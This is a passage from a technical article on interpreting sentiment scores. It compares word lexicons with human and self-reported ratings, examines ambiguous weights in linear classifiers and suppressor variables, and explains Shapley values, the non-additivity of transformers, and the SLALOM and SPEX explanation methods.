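Reagan and colleagues scored a large collection of English books by decade, using six lexicons. With five of them, "war" contributed most to lowering the score of the 1940s. The sixth, OL, has no entry for "war" and scored the decade as happier than the collection as a whole. The top words in its graph are "great", "support" and "like". Reagan and colleagues suspect that "great" often comes from "the Great War" or "the Great Depression", and a reader of the graph might have caught that error. But nothing in the graph shows that "war" is missing, so a reader would notice only by knowing about the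 war or comparing the graph with the others.

Reporting the lexicon's coverage alongside the graph helps only a little. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) examines interviews with people with and without depression, and LIWC covers about 96% of the words in the English interviews and 72% to 83% in the Chinese interviews. This gap is a good reason not to compare scores between the two languages. Even the 96% figure offers limited reassurance, because LIWC includes many function words that are frequent in any text. Covering the word "not" also doesn't enable the program to identify which words "not" negates.

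A word can also change its meaning without changing its frequency. Suppose "critical" makes up 1% of the words in two sets of messages, but is a complaint in one and a machine's alert in the other. Because its share is the same in both, its contribution is zero and it has no bar. Gallagher and colleagues' generalised formula would show the difference only if someone had already given the word a separate score for each set. A misread word that is equally common in both texts cancels out for the same reason, which makes the comparison sounder, although both averages may still be wrong.

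A graph also doesn't have room for every word. In the labMT comparison of the two presidents, the top fifty words account for only a little more than a quarter of the total movement in the score, counting both rises and falls. Thousands of shorter bars make up the rest, and few readers will inspect them. The "mar*" error is easy to see in the graph because a single bad entry matched so many words. A thousand rare misreadings that all moved the score in the same direction could distort it as much without any of them reaching the top fifty.

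### Word use and feeling

One way to test whether a lexicon score measures emotion is to have people rate the same texts. In *Policy events, emotional fluctuations, and vaccination behavior*, two people rated 600 Chinese social media posts about HPV vaccines, and a lexicon's scores correlated closely with their ratings, at 0.89 and 0.87. In *The Assessment of Body Image Based on Large Language Model*, five people rated 500 posts for how the writers saw their own bodies. The correlations were only 0.515 to 0.625, even though the researchers had built their lexicon for this purpose.

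A lexicon can also do better on some emotions than on others. *Digital Affective Resilience* compares a Chinese emotion lexicon with human coding of 1,000 comments about anxiety. The lexicon correctly identified 80% of the comments that the coders had marked as happy but only 60% of those marked as disgusted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studies users who protested against the withdrawal of an AI model. Its lexicon for claims about rights agreed only moderately with human coders (a kappa of about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers treat the lexicon as a coarse tool for finding broad patterns.

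Some researchers now use AI models as the readers. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compares LIWC with a language model's readings of texts about daily stress. The correlation was 0.632 for positive emotion but only 0.080 for anxiety, so they can hardly both measure anxiety well. Even high agreement would not have shown that both were accurate. In *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026), labMT correlates at 0.412 with a happiness score from an AI model, and the researchers caution that both measures rely on the same language.

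Readers can judge what a text expresses, but for what its writer felt one has to ask the writer. Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, applied five lexicons, including LIWC, ANEW and VADER, to three collections of texts whose authors had reported their own emotions. The results depended far more on the kind of text than on the lexicon:

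- In 193 short monologues about very positive or very negative experiences, the scores for positive and negative emotion correlated with the speakers' own ratings at 0.51 to 0.64, and with observers' ratings at 0.55 to 0.73.
- In 602 written accounts of rejecting another person socially, the correlations with the emotions that the writers remembered were only 0.07 to 0.20.
- In video conversations of about half an hour between strangers, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.07, and no significant link held up in both halves of the data.

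The monologues were an easy test. The researchers who collected them asked for strongly emotional events and kept only clearly emotional accounts, so the choice of event would influence both the words and the ratings. Conversations between strangers are closer to the tweets and messages that people usually score with lexicons.

Munin and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result in the conversations. People may be bad at summing up half an hour of feelings in one rating, in which case the words might be the better measure. Or people's words may reflect their feelings less closely when nobody has asked them to talk about an emotional experience. Several earlier studies of text messages, social media posts and everyday speech also found no significant link with self-reports. This favours the second explanation, but the data cannot rule out the first.

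VADER's compound score failed on the conversations because it approaches its maximum in long texts with mostly positive words. It gave 99.2% of the conversations a score of 1, so Munin and colleagues had to drop it.

An analyst who skips such checks can reach quite different conclusions with different lexicons. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries*, scored a large collection of news with 37 lexicon-based measures and related each one to the US president's approval ratings. The strength of the statistical evidence varied widely with the measure, so a researcher who tried several could have picked a convenient one. Chan and colleagues advise against taking a lexicon's validity for granted, but many researchers do. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025) reviews 43 software engineering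 papers that used LIWC. In 26 of them, the researchers did not formally evaluate LIWC's output, and in 16 others they tested only the tools or models they had built with it.

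## Linear classifiers trained on data: exact contributions, ambiguous weights

Each word's contribution to a linear classifier's log-odds can be calculated exactly, as with a lexicon score. But unlike a lexicon's human-rated weight, a learned weight depends on the training texts and often on the other words in the model. It can therefore mislead anyone who takes it as a fact about the word, even though it is correct as part of the calculation.

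### Weights from counting

Naive Bayes is a common linear classifier whose weights anyone can work out by hand. It is "naive" because it assumes that, among reviews of the same kind, words occur independently of one another. The probability of a whole review is then the product of its words' separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Reagan and colleagues give the derivation in an appendix to their 2016 draft. It leads to this formula for the log-odds of a positive review:

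*z* = ln(*P*⁺/*P*⁻) + Σ *c* ln(*p*⁺/*p*⁻)

*P*⁺ and *P*⁻ are the shares of positive and negative reviews in the training data, and *c* is the number of times a word occurs in the text. *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the word's shares of all the words in the positive and negative training reviews. A word that is twice as common in positive reviews as in negative ones therefore has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69.

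Jurafsky and Martin train a miniature classifier on five snippets of film reviews. The negative ones are "just plain boring", "entirely predictable and lacks energy" and "no surprises and very few laughs". The positive ones are "very powerful" and "the most fun film of the summer". The program adds 1 to every count so that no word has a probability of zero. With 20 different words in the data, the share of "fun" is (1 + 1)/(9 + 20) in the positive snippets and (0 + 1)/(14 + 20) in the negative ones, so its weight is ln(68/29), or 0.85. The same arithmetic gives the other weights:

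| Word | Negative count | Positive count | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 2 | +1.26 |
| fun | 0 | 1 | +0.85 |
| predictable | 1 | 0 | −0.53 |
| no | 1 | 0 | −0.53 |
| laughs | 1 | 0 | −0.53 |
| and | 2 | 0 | −0.94 |

Jurafsky and Martin then classify the phrase "predictable with no fun". The classifier ignores "with" because the word never occurred in training. The constant is ln(2/3), or −0.41, and the total is −0.41 − 0.53 − 0.53 + 0.85 = −0.62. The probability that the phrase is positive is therefore 0.35, so the classifier correctly labels it negative.

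Every contribution is exact, but some of the weights are odd. "The" counts for more than "fun" because it happens to occur twice in one positive snippet. "Laughs" counts against a film because it occurs only in "very few laughs", whereas labMT's raters put it among the happiest words, at 8.18. More data would soon correct the weight of "the", but would change the weight of "laughs" only if reviewers mostly mention laughs when a film has plenty of them.

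### Godzilla and the wedding pages

Two hundred full reviews are still too few to remove accidental word weights. Reagan and colleagues trained a Naive Bayes classifier on a random tenth of 2,000 film reviews and tested it on the rest. Over 100 trainings, it correctly classified an average of 75.7% of individual reviews, more than the lexicons did.

The words with the most extreme weights were largely film titles, characters and actors' names. In one training run, "Flynt" was 27 times as likely in a positive review as in a negative one, giving it a weight of 3.3. "Truman", "Shrek" and "Cusack" were also among the ten most positive words, and "Godzilla" was the most negative. In another run, on a different random tenth, the top positive words were "Shrek", "poker" and "shark", and "Travolta" was among the most negative. Only "Shrek" and "Bulworth" were among the ten most positive words both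 times, and the two lists of negative words had no words in common. Yet the classifier's accuracy hardly changed from one run to the next.

Such weights are useful for film reviews, since a film's title is evidence of a negative review if most reviewers disliked the film, but they are useless for most other texts. Reagan and colleagues trained the classifier five times and used it to rank the 24 sections of the New York Times by happiness. "Television" was by far the happiest section after one training and by far the least happy after another. Between the same two trainings, "Travel" went from last place to first. In the Society section, which has many wedding announcements, "Truman" and "Charles" raised the score most after one training, while "Godzilla", "Hill" and "Jennifer" lowered it most.

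This was a harsh test, because the classifier was trained on only 200 reviews and then used to score a newspaper. A larger training set of newspaper articles would have given steadier and more suitable weights, but someone would have had to label the articles first. A lexicon avoids this instability because its weights are fixed.

However, the list of words exposed the reliance on names as readily as a word shift graph exposes a bad lexicon entry, so the test doesn't show that trained classifiers are harder to inspect. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge this by criticizing only nonlinear methods as opaque.

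### Why "problems" can be a good sign

Some weights look wrong even when the classifier has ample data and works well. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon reviews from five product categories. Each classifier learned from 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five, and had an F1 of at least 0.90 on new reviews. The inputs were word counts, scaled down for words found in many reviews. This scaling keeps the log-odds additive.

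"Problems" had a positive weight, although the Opinion Lexicon scores it as negative. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The classifiers ignored very common words, and standard lists of these include "no", so the weight of "problems" probably reflects the whole phrase. "Fit" had a negative weight in the automotive reviews because customers mention it mainly when a part does not fit. "Minutes" had a positive weight for car products, because customers write about installing them in minutes, and a negative weight for pet products, because customers write about them breaking within minutes.

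Qu and colleagues chose words that also helped to classify new reviews, and removing them made the classifier significantly less accurate, so these weights are neither accidents nor mistakes. To find the puzzling words, they used a language model to estimate how positive each word sounds in a review. Its estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's judgments of 600 words.

They then studied what would help people understand such weights. They recruited 300 people and showed each of them four puzzling words. For each word, the participants judged whether it pointed to a positive or a negative review and listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. They also decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Fifty people received no help. The others, in five groups of fifty, saw one or two of these aids:

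- a pie chart showing what share of the training reviews with the word were positive
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- up to five typical phrases for each side, such as "no more problems" and "problems since", with three sample reviews for each phrase

People without help judged the direction correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. They both judged the direction correctly and accepted the word as strong evidence only 25% of the time. The table shows which aids led to a statistically significant improvement.

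| Aid | Judging the direction | Also accepting the word as evidence | Listing valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Phrases | yes | no | yes |
| Reviews and pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Phrases and pie chart | yes | yes | yes |

The pie chart alone did not make people more likely to find the system understandable, helpful or trustworthy, but adding reviews or phrases to it did. None of the aids made people more confident in their answers.

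Qu and colleagues recommend combining the pie chart with one of the other aids. The case for the chart is weaker than the table suggests, because the chart makes the direction of the weight almost obvious. Also, the correct answer to whether the system should use the word was always yes, so an aid that only made people more willing to agree would have scored well. The study therefore cannot show whether any of the aids helps people reject a bad weight, such as that of "Jennifer". Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a weight without understanding it.

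The situations that people listed are a better measure of understanding, and by that measure the phrases helped with or without the chart. Some participants worked out subtle reasons for themselves, such as one who explained a negative weight by noting that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works".

The phrases come from the training reviews and aren't part of the classifier. The classifier's full table of weights would show that "problems" counts in a review's favour, but not why, since that depends on how customers write.

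### Words that share a weight

A Naive Bayes weight depends on the word's own counts and the overall number of words in each class. Logistic regression instead adjusts all the weights together until their sums fit the labels as well as possible. According to *Logistic Regression Classifiers* (O'Connor, 2020), one advantage is that words that tend to occur together no longer count double.

Suppose the phrase "stainless steel" is four times as common in positive reviews of kettles as in negative ones, and neither word occurs without the other. Naive Bayes gives each word a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. Together they add 2.77 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a positive review by 16, but the evidence justifies only a factor of 4. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst (2017) warn that this double counting can make a classifier less accurate and its probabilities less reliable.

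Logistic regression would learn weights that add up to about 1.39. But the reviews contain no information on how to divide this total between the two words. All of these classifiers give every training review the same score:

| | "stainless" | "steel" | Both words | "steel" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Classifier B | 1.39 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| Classifier C | 5.00 | −3.61 | 1.39 | −3.61 |

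Someone who reads the weights would conclude that "steel" is a good sign, irrelevant or a very bad sign, depending on the classifier. Accuracy on reviews like these cannot show which conclusion is right, because the three classifiers are equally accurate. They differ only when a review mentions "steel" by itself. Most programs add a penalty for large weights, usually on their squares, which favours the equal split of classifier A. The weight of "steel" is then partly a result of the penalty.

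Few pairs of words are this inseparable, so real data usually contain some information about how to split the weight between two words. But the more often the words occur together, the less information there is, and small changes in the data or the program can shift weight from one to the other. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), two logistic regression programs that should in theory have produced the same classifier gave slightly different weights.

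### Weights on words that are no evidence

Fitting the weights together can also give a large weight to something that, taken alone, is no evidence at all. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use a simple example with two inputs:

*x*₁ = signal + noise

*x*₂ = noise

The model has to recover the signal. The input *x*₁ is the signal plus noise, and *x*₂ is the same noise alone, so *x*₂ is useless by itself. Subtracting *x*₂ from *x*₁ removes the noise: *x*₁ − *x*₂ = signal + noise − noise = signal. The best weights are therefore 1 and −1, which are equal in size even though only *x*₁ contains the signal. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction only by removing noise from another input.

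Pet-product reviews could contain such a word. Suppose reviewers use "great" either as praise or in the breed name Great Dane, and owners of Great Danes are as satisfied as everyone else. The count of "great" is then the amount of praise plus the number of mentions of the breed, and the count of "Dane" is the number of mentions of the breed. A weight of 1 on "great" and −1 on "Dane" recovers the amount of praise exactly. In "My Great Dane sleeps on it", "great" contributes +1 and "Dane" contributes −1, so they sum to zero.

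A lexicon that scores "great" as positive would wrongly score this sentence as praise. The trained classifier avoids this error without a rule about breeds, but it does so by giving "Dane" a negative weight, which misleadingly suggests that the word itself expresses a complaint.

Unlike "Dane", "problems" really is more common in positive reviews. Qu and colleagues' pie chart would show a majority of positive reviews for "problems" and an even split for "Dane". Because Naive Bayes weights each word separately, it would give "Dane" a weight of about zero and so count "Great Dane" as praise. Qu and colleagues also checked whether accuracy drops without the word, but this does not distinguish the two cases, because removing "Dane" would lower accuracy too.

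"Godzilla" is a different case because it was associated with negative reviews only in the training sample. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, compare suppressors with watermarks that happen to accompany one class of training images. A model that relies on the watermark may fail on new images without it, whereas a suppressor improves predictions. They note that explanation methods do not distinguish the two, so a user who finds an odd word with a large weight cannot tell from the weight alone whether to remove it.

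### What a linear weight explains

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use suppressors to argue against the common belief that linear models are self-explanatory. They argue that people who read that a feature is important assume it is related to what the model predicts. Yet even the best possible linear model can give a suppressor an arbitrarily larger weight than an informative input. If *x*₂ contained only a tenth of the noise, its best weight would be −10, ten times the size of the weight on the informative input.

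The same weights can also mean different things. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ were unrelated, a weight of −1 on *x*₂ would normally mean that *x*₂ is evidence against a positive label. In the example above, it means only that *x*₂ cancels noise. Haufe and colleagues conclude that interpreting even a simple model requires knowing how its inputs are related in the data.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor. Suppose a substance in the blood indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although both get the disease equally often. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct for this difference. A doctor who sees a large weight on sex may wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk.

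The weights still describe the model correctly, since "Dane" lowers the score by 1 wherever it occurs. Wilming, Budding and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model's output from features that are related to what it predicts, and they count the suppressor among the influential ones. However, adding the full name "Great Dane" to a review leaves the score unchanged. This also follows from the weights, but a reader who looks only at the entry for "Dane" will miss it.

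The reply succeeds for anyone who asks how the program calculated a particular score. It does not help a manufacturer who wants to know what makes customers unhappy, though a ranked list of weights is easily read as an answer to that question. The two-variable examples prove that suppressors can distort such lists, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues demonstrated the same effect in artificial images, but it is unclear how often this happens with the words of real reviews.

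As a remedy for linear models, Haufe and colleagues have proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the two-input example, the value for *x*₂ is zero because the output is the pure signal, which is unrelated to the noise. "Dane" would also get zero. Brain researchers use this conversion to interpret models that predict behaviour from brain scans, as in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

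The conversion would also solve the problem with "stainless steel". All three classifiers give the training reviews the same scores, so the covariances are the same however the program divided the weight. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that the calculation should use the model's output, not the true labels, because otherwise it would explain the task instead of the model.

But the converted values no longer divide the score among the words. In classifier B, "steel" has a weight of zero and contributes nothing to any review's score, yet its covariance with the output is as high as that of "stainless". The covariances show which words go with a high score, but accounting for one review's score requires the weights, including the −1 for "Dane".

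## Why word contributions are not unique when words interact

Each word makes a definite contribution to a linear classifier's log-odds, even though the weights can be hard to interpret. When one word changes the effect of another, several reasonable rules assign the same word different contributions. In VADER's score for the kettle sentence, for example, deleting "good" raised or lowered the result depending on whether "not" was still there. Any score that handles negation properly behaves the same way.

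### No set of word weights can handle "not"

Suppose a score should be positive for favourable texts and negative for unfavourable ones, and that it consists of a constant *b* plus a weight for each word. Let the weights of "good", "bad" and "not" be *g*, *d* and *n*. The score then has to meet four conditions:

- "good" is favourable: *b* + *g* > 0
- "bad" is unfavourable: *b* + *d* < 0
- "not good" is unfavourable: *b* + *n* + *g* < 0
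- "not bad" is favourable: *b* + *n* + *d* > 0

Adding the conditions for "good" and "not bad" gives 2*b* + *g* + *n* + *d* > 0. Adding those for "bad" and "not good" gives 2*b* + *g* + *n* + *d* < 0. The same sum cannot be both positive and negative, so no weights meet all four conditions.

The proof still holds under small changes to the score. If the cut-off between favourable and unfavourable is not zero, subtracting it from the constant makes it zero. The proof also covers averages, because a lexicon average lies above the neutral point exactly when the words' signed distances from neutral add up to more than zero. If a word's weight depends on its position, comparing "very good" and "very bad" with "not good" and "not bad" leads to the same contradiction, because "good" and "bad" always come second.

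An additive score can still give the correct sign to any three of the four phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". With weights of +2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −3 for "not", only "not bad" gets the wrong sign, with a score of −5. The classifier loses little accuracy if few reviewers write "not bad". Its makers can also give "not good" and "not bad" their own weights, as if each were an extra word. All four signs can then be correct, but the new weights belong to pairs of words, so someone who wants a number for "not" alone has to decide how to split them.

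### Three answers for "good"

To say what a word contributes to a score of any kind, one has to know what the score would be with some of the words missing. Let *f* be the score when only the words in brackets are present, and suppose a classifier gives these four results:

- *f*(no words) = 0
- *f*(not) = 0
- *f*(good) = 2
- *f*(not, good) = −1

The interaction between the two words is the part of the score that their separate effects don't account for:

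*f*(not, good) − *f*(not) − *f*(good) + *f*(no words) = −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −3

Separately, the words would bring the score to +2. Together they bring it to −1, which is 3 points lower.

There are at least three ways to measure what "good" contributes. Adding it to an empty text raises the score by 2. Deleting it from "not good" changes the score from −1 to 0, so its presence lowers the score by 1. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding "good" over every order in which the words can be added. If "good" comes first it adds 2, and if it comes after "not" it subtracts 1, so its Shapley value is +0.5.

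| Rule | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the word to an empty text | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Delete the word from the full text | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Shapley value | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Lloyd Shapley devised the value for games in which several players share a joint gain. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are words and the gain is the score. For a text of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

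φ(*i*) = Σ [*f*(*T* and *i*) − *f*(*T*)] / [*n* × C(*n* − 1, *t*)]

The sum runs over every set *T* of the other words, including the empty set. Here *t* is the number of words in *T*, and C(*n* − 1, *t*) is the number of sets of that size, so each size counts equally.

Shapley values always add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty one, which is −1 here. The contributions from the other two rules do not add up to −1. Shapley's rule is the only one that always matches this difference and also has three other properties. It gives equal credit to words with the same effect and no credit to a word that never changes the score. When two scores are added together, each word's contribution to the sum is the sum of its contributions to the two scores.

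These attractive properties don't make +0.5 the true contribution of "good". Crediting "good" with +2 and "not" with −3 also adds up to −1, and many English speakers would prefer this division because "good" is praise and "not" reverses it. The Shapley value instead divides the interaction of −3 equally between the two words, because its formula doesn't depend on grammar. The four scores are the same under either division, so they can't show which one is right.

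The equal division also applies to longer texts. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that any model's output can be split into terms for single inputs, pairs and larger groups, and that the Shapley values are weighted sums of these terms. In the simplest split, a group's term is the model's output for that group minus the terms for all smaller groups within it, and each word in the group receives an equal share of that term.

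VADER's total for "not very good", before its final conversion, is −1.623. The total is 1.900 for "good" alone, 2.193 for "very good" and −1.406 for "not good". Without "good", the total is zero.

| Term | Amount | Share of "good" | Share of "very" | Share of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" alone | +1.900 | +1.900 | | |
| "very" with "good" | +0.293 | +0.147 | +0.147 | |
| "not" with "good" | −3.306 | −1.653 | | −1.653 |
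| all three words | −0.510 | −0.170 | −0.170 | −0.170 |
| Total | −1.623 | +0.224 | −0.023 | −1.823 |

The last row shows the three Shapley values. "Very" raises the score of "good" by 0.293 and lowers the score of "not good" by 0.217. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so the Shapley value of "very" is close to zero. Someone who saw only the Shapley values would conclude that VADER almost ignores "very".

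### When the rules agree

For an additive score, the choice of rule makes no difference. If *f* is a constant plus a weight for each word that is present, adding a word with weight *w* always changes the score by *w*, whichever other words are there. The word therefore contributes *w* when someone adds it to an empty text, *w* when someone deletes it from the full text, and *w* on average over all orders. The interaction between any two words is zero:

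(*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂) − (*b* + *w*₁) − (*b* + *w*₂) + *b* = 0

Conversely, if each word changes the score by the same amount in every context, then the score of any text is a constant plus the sum of those amounts, because the text can be built up one word at a time. So additive scores, and only additive scores, can be divided among the words without choosing a rule for sharing the credit. They are self-explanatory in this sense, although this doesn't explain why "Dane" has a weight of −1.

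For every other score, including a linear classifier's probability and a lexicon average such as labMT's, a list of contributions depends on choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods in use and conclude that none is free of assumptions. In their view, the most consequential choice for Shapley values is often *f* itself, because someone has to decide how to treat an absent word. Replacing the word with a fixed substitute and averaging the score over likely replacements can give different Shapley values for the same classifier and text.

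Most texts also have too many subsets of words to compute the values exactly. An eight-word review has 256 subsets, but a 200-word review has about 10⁶⁰, so tools such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

### A transformer and a repeated word

None of this would matter much if trained transformers turned out to be additive in practice. One might expect them to be when the data call for it, since a flexible model should be able to learn something as simple as a sum. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that an idealised transformer cannot. The proof looks at a text that consists of a single word, such as "perfect", repeated *k* times:

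1. Every token starts with the same list of numbers, because every token is the same word.
2. Attention weights depend on how well the tokens' lists match. All of them match equally well, and the weights must add up to 1, so each is 1/*k*.
3. The weighted sum of *k* identical lists, each with weight 1/*k*, is the same list again.
4. The rest of the calculation therefore receives the same input however large *k* is, and so does every later layer.

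The output for "perfect perfect perfect" is thus the same as for "perfect". In a sum of word weights, each repetition would add the weight of "perfect" again, so the outputs can match only if that weight is zero. The proof also covers weights that vary with a word's position. No transformer of this kind is additive unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof assumes, as a simplification, that the transformer has no information about position. Ordinary transformers do, so their lists for the first and the second "perfect" differ from the start. Leemann and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size to do so. This argument makes their claim plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

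A smaller gap in the proof is that it treats the special token BERT places before every text as an ordinary word. In a real BERT, that token's share of the attention can shrink as the text gets longer, so the output could vary with *k* even without information about position.

In their experiments, Leemann and colleagues generated texts at random from ten words, each with a known weight, for example +1.5 for "perfect", −1.5 for "worst" and 0 for "movie". They drew each text's label with log-odds equal to the sum of its words' weights, so a purely additive model would have been correct. Then they trained several unmodified models on these texts and tested them on "perfect" repeated a growing number of times. A simple network without attention followed the rising sum fairly well. BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 gave almost the same output for every length, and adding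 layers did not change this.

An additive model cannot reproduce the log-odds that one four-layer BERT produced. BERT's output was 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", so in an additive model "perfect" in second place would have to contribute 0. BERT's output for "worst" was −2.6, so an additive model would also have to give "worst perfect" a score of −2.6. BERT's output for that phrase was instead 0.0, close to the average of the two words' scores.

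These test texts were unlike the training texts, which averaged 15 words and in which only one word in 20 was "perfect". A model can fail to match a sum of word contributions on a row of identical words and still come close to one on ordinary texts. The theorem rules out an exact match on all texts, but explaining one review requires only a good approximation for that review and its near variants.

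### SLALOM: two numbers per word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates a complex one so that people can read it instead. They call it SLALOM. It assigns each token a value *v* and an importance *s*, and computes the log-odds as a weighted average of the values:

*F* = α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + α_N*v*_N, where α_i = *e*^(*s*_i) / (*e*^(*s*₁) + … + *e*^(*s*_N))

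The weights α are always positive and add up to 1, as attention weights do. A word's value is the score of a text that contains only that word. Its importance determines how much that value counts when the text has other words. "The" can have a positive value and still hardly affect a review's score, because its importance is low.

In principle, one can measure both numbers with very short texts. Suppose one word alone scores 3, another scores −1, and the two together score 2. The pair's score lies three quarters of the way from −1 to 3, so the first word has a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25. The ratio of the weights is 3 to 1, so the words' importances differ by ln 3, or 1.10. This procedure is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues instead fit the numbers to thousands of outputs. One version uses random pairs of words from the review. Another, designed to be more accurate,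 uses copies of the review with up to five words removed.

An averaged lexicon score is a special case of SLALOM. If all *N* matched words have the same importance *s*, every weight becomes

α = *e*^*s* / (*N* × *e*^*s*) = 1/*N*

and the formula reduces to *F* = (*v*₁ + … + *v*_N)/*N*. With labMT's word scores as the values, and a weight of zero for every word without an entry, this is labMT's average. The theorem therefore excludes sums of word weights but not averages. The labMT score of "laughter" repeated a hundred times is 8.50, the same as for a single "laughter", and the idealised transformer's output stays constant in just the same way.

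The effect of deleting a word takes a familiar form too. In SLALOM, a word's presence changes the score by

α(*v* − *F*)/(1 − α)

With α = 1/*N*, this becomes (*v* − *F*)/(*N* − 1), the leave-one-out effect of an averaged lexicon. So here too, a mildly positive word can lower the score of a very positive review.

SLALOM also inherits a weakness from averages. The sign of *F* depends only on the sum of the products *e*^*s* × *v*, since the divisor is always positive. The proof about "not" still holds when these products replace the weights *g*, *d* and *n*. So SLALOM cannot classify "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" all correctly, whatever values and importances it uses. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it works at the level of single tokens and does not cover the meaning of phrases.

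The fixed values can still show how a classifier treats such words. Leemann and colleagues fitted SLALOM to a BERT model trained on film reviews. The influential words with strongly negative values included "never", "without", "somehow", "anyway" and "surprised", which aren't complaints in themselves. With four small edits to a positive review, such as adding some of these words, they got the model to classify it as negative while leaving its meaning essentially unchanged.

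### Amounts and rankings

Whether SLALOM is better than an additive explanation depends on the task. In one test, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in the classifier's output. The squared error of SLALOM's more accurate version was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method. They had fitted this version to similar data, which probably helped, but the result is evidence that a weighted average describes real classifiers better than a sum does.

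The advantage disappeared when they deleted the top-ranked words and measured how fast the prediction collapsed. A higher figure means a faster collapse, and hence a better choice of words. The averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 were:

| Reviews | SHAP | SLALOM, fitted to word pairs | SLALOM, fitted to near-complete texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDB) | 0.868 | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 0.854 | 0.801 | 0.687 |

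SHAP, which gives each word a single number, did as well as SLALOM on the film reviews and better on the restaurant reviews. These results suggest that the mismatch between transformers and additive explanations is less harmful than Leemann and colleagues imply when they call it alarming. Deleting the top-ranked words tests only their order, and an additive explanation can rank words usefully even though it is wrong about how much the score would change.

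The fit to the artificial ten-word texts also varied between models. For a one-layer BERT, the mean squared error was 0.26 with a sum of word weights and 0.07 with SLALOM. For a two-layer GPT-2, the errors were 0.25 and 0.22, so the sum fit nearly as well as SLALOM.

SLALOM does run faster than SHAP. With 5,000 samples per explanation, its word-pair version took about 2 seconds and SHAP took about 12.

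### Reporting the interactions

One can report an interaction as a separate item instead of dividing it among its words. For "not good", the list would then have two entries, +2 for "good" and −3 for the pair, and one would not need a rule for splitting the −3.

Interactions between words are hard to find because there are so many possible combinations. A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples, and older methods checked every combination up to a chosen size. According to Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, this limited those methods to about 20 inputs. Their method handles about 1,000.

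SPEX relies on the assumption that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few words. The program replaces many different combinations of words with a mask token, runs the classifier on each version of the text and records the outputs. It chooses the combinations according to an error-correcting code, which normally lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. SPEX uses the code to identify which words act together, based on how the outputs vary. For 100 words and interactions of up to five words, this takes about 20,000 runs of the classifier, whereas there are 75 million groups of exactly five words. The method can fail if many interactions matter at once.

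Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that give each word one number mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. The positive score for "never" is defensible because masking the word turns the classifier's score negative, but a reader who sees "fails" marked as positive will probably suspect a mistake. SPEX reports "never fails" as a positive pair, which readers can understand immediately.

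Kang and colleagues also gave the language model GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. They asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, and the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP ranked the two occurrences of "trolley" as the words that contributed most to the error. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the original puzzle. The group of words fits that reading better than "trolley" alone does, but confirming it would require further tests, such as rewording the puzzle.

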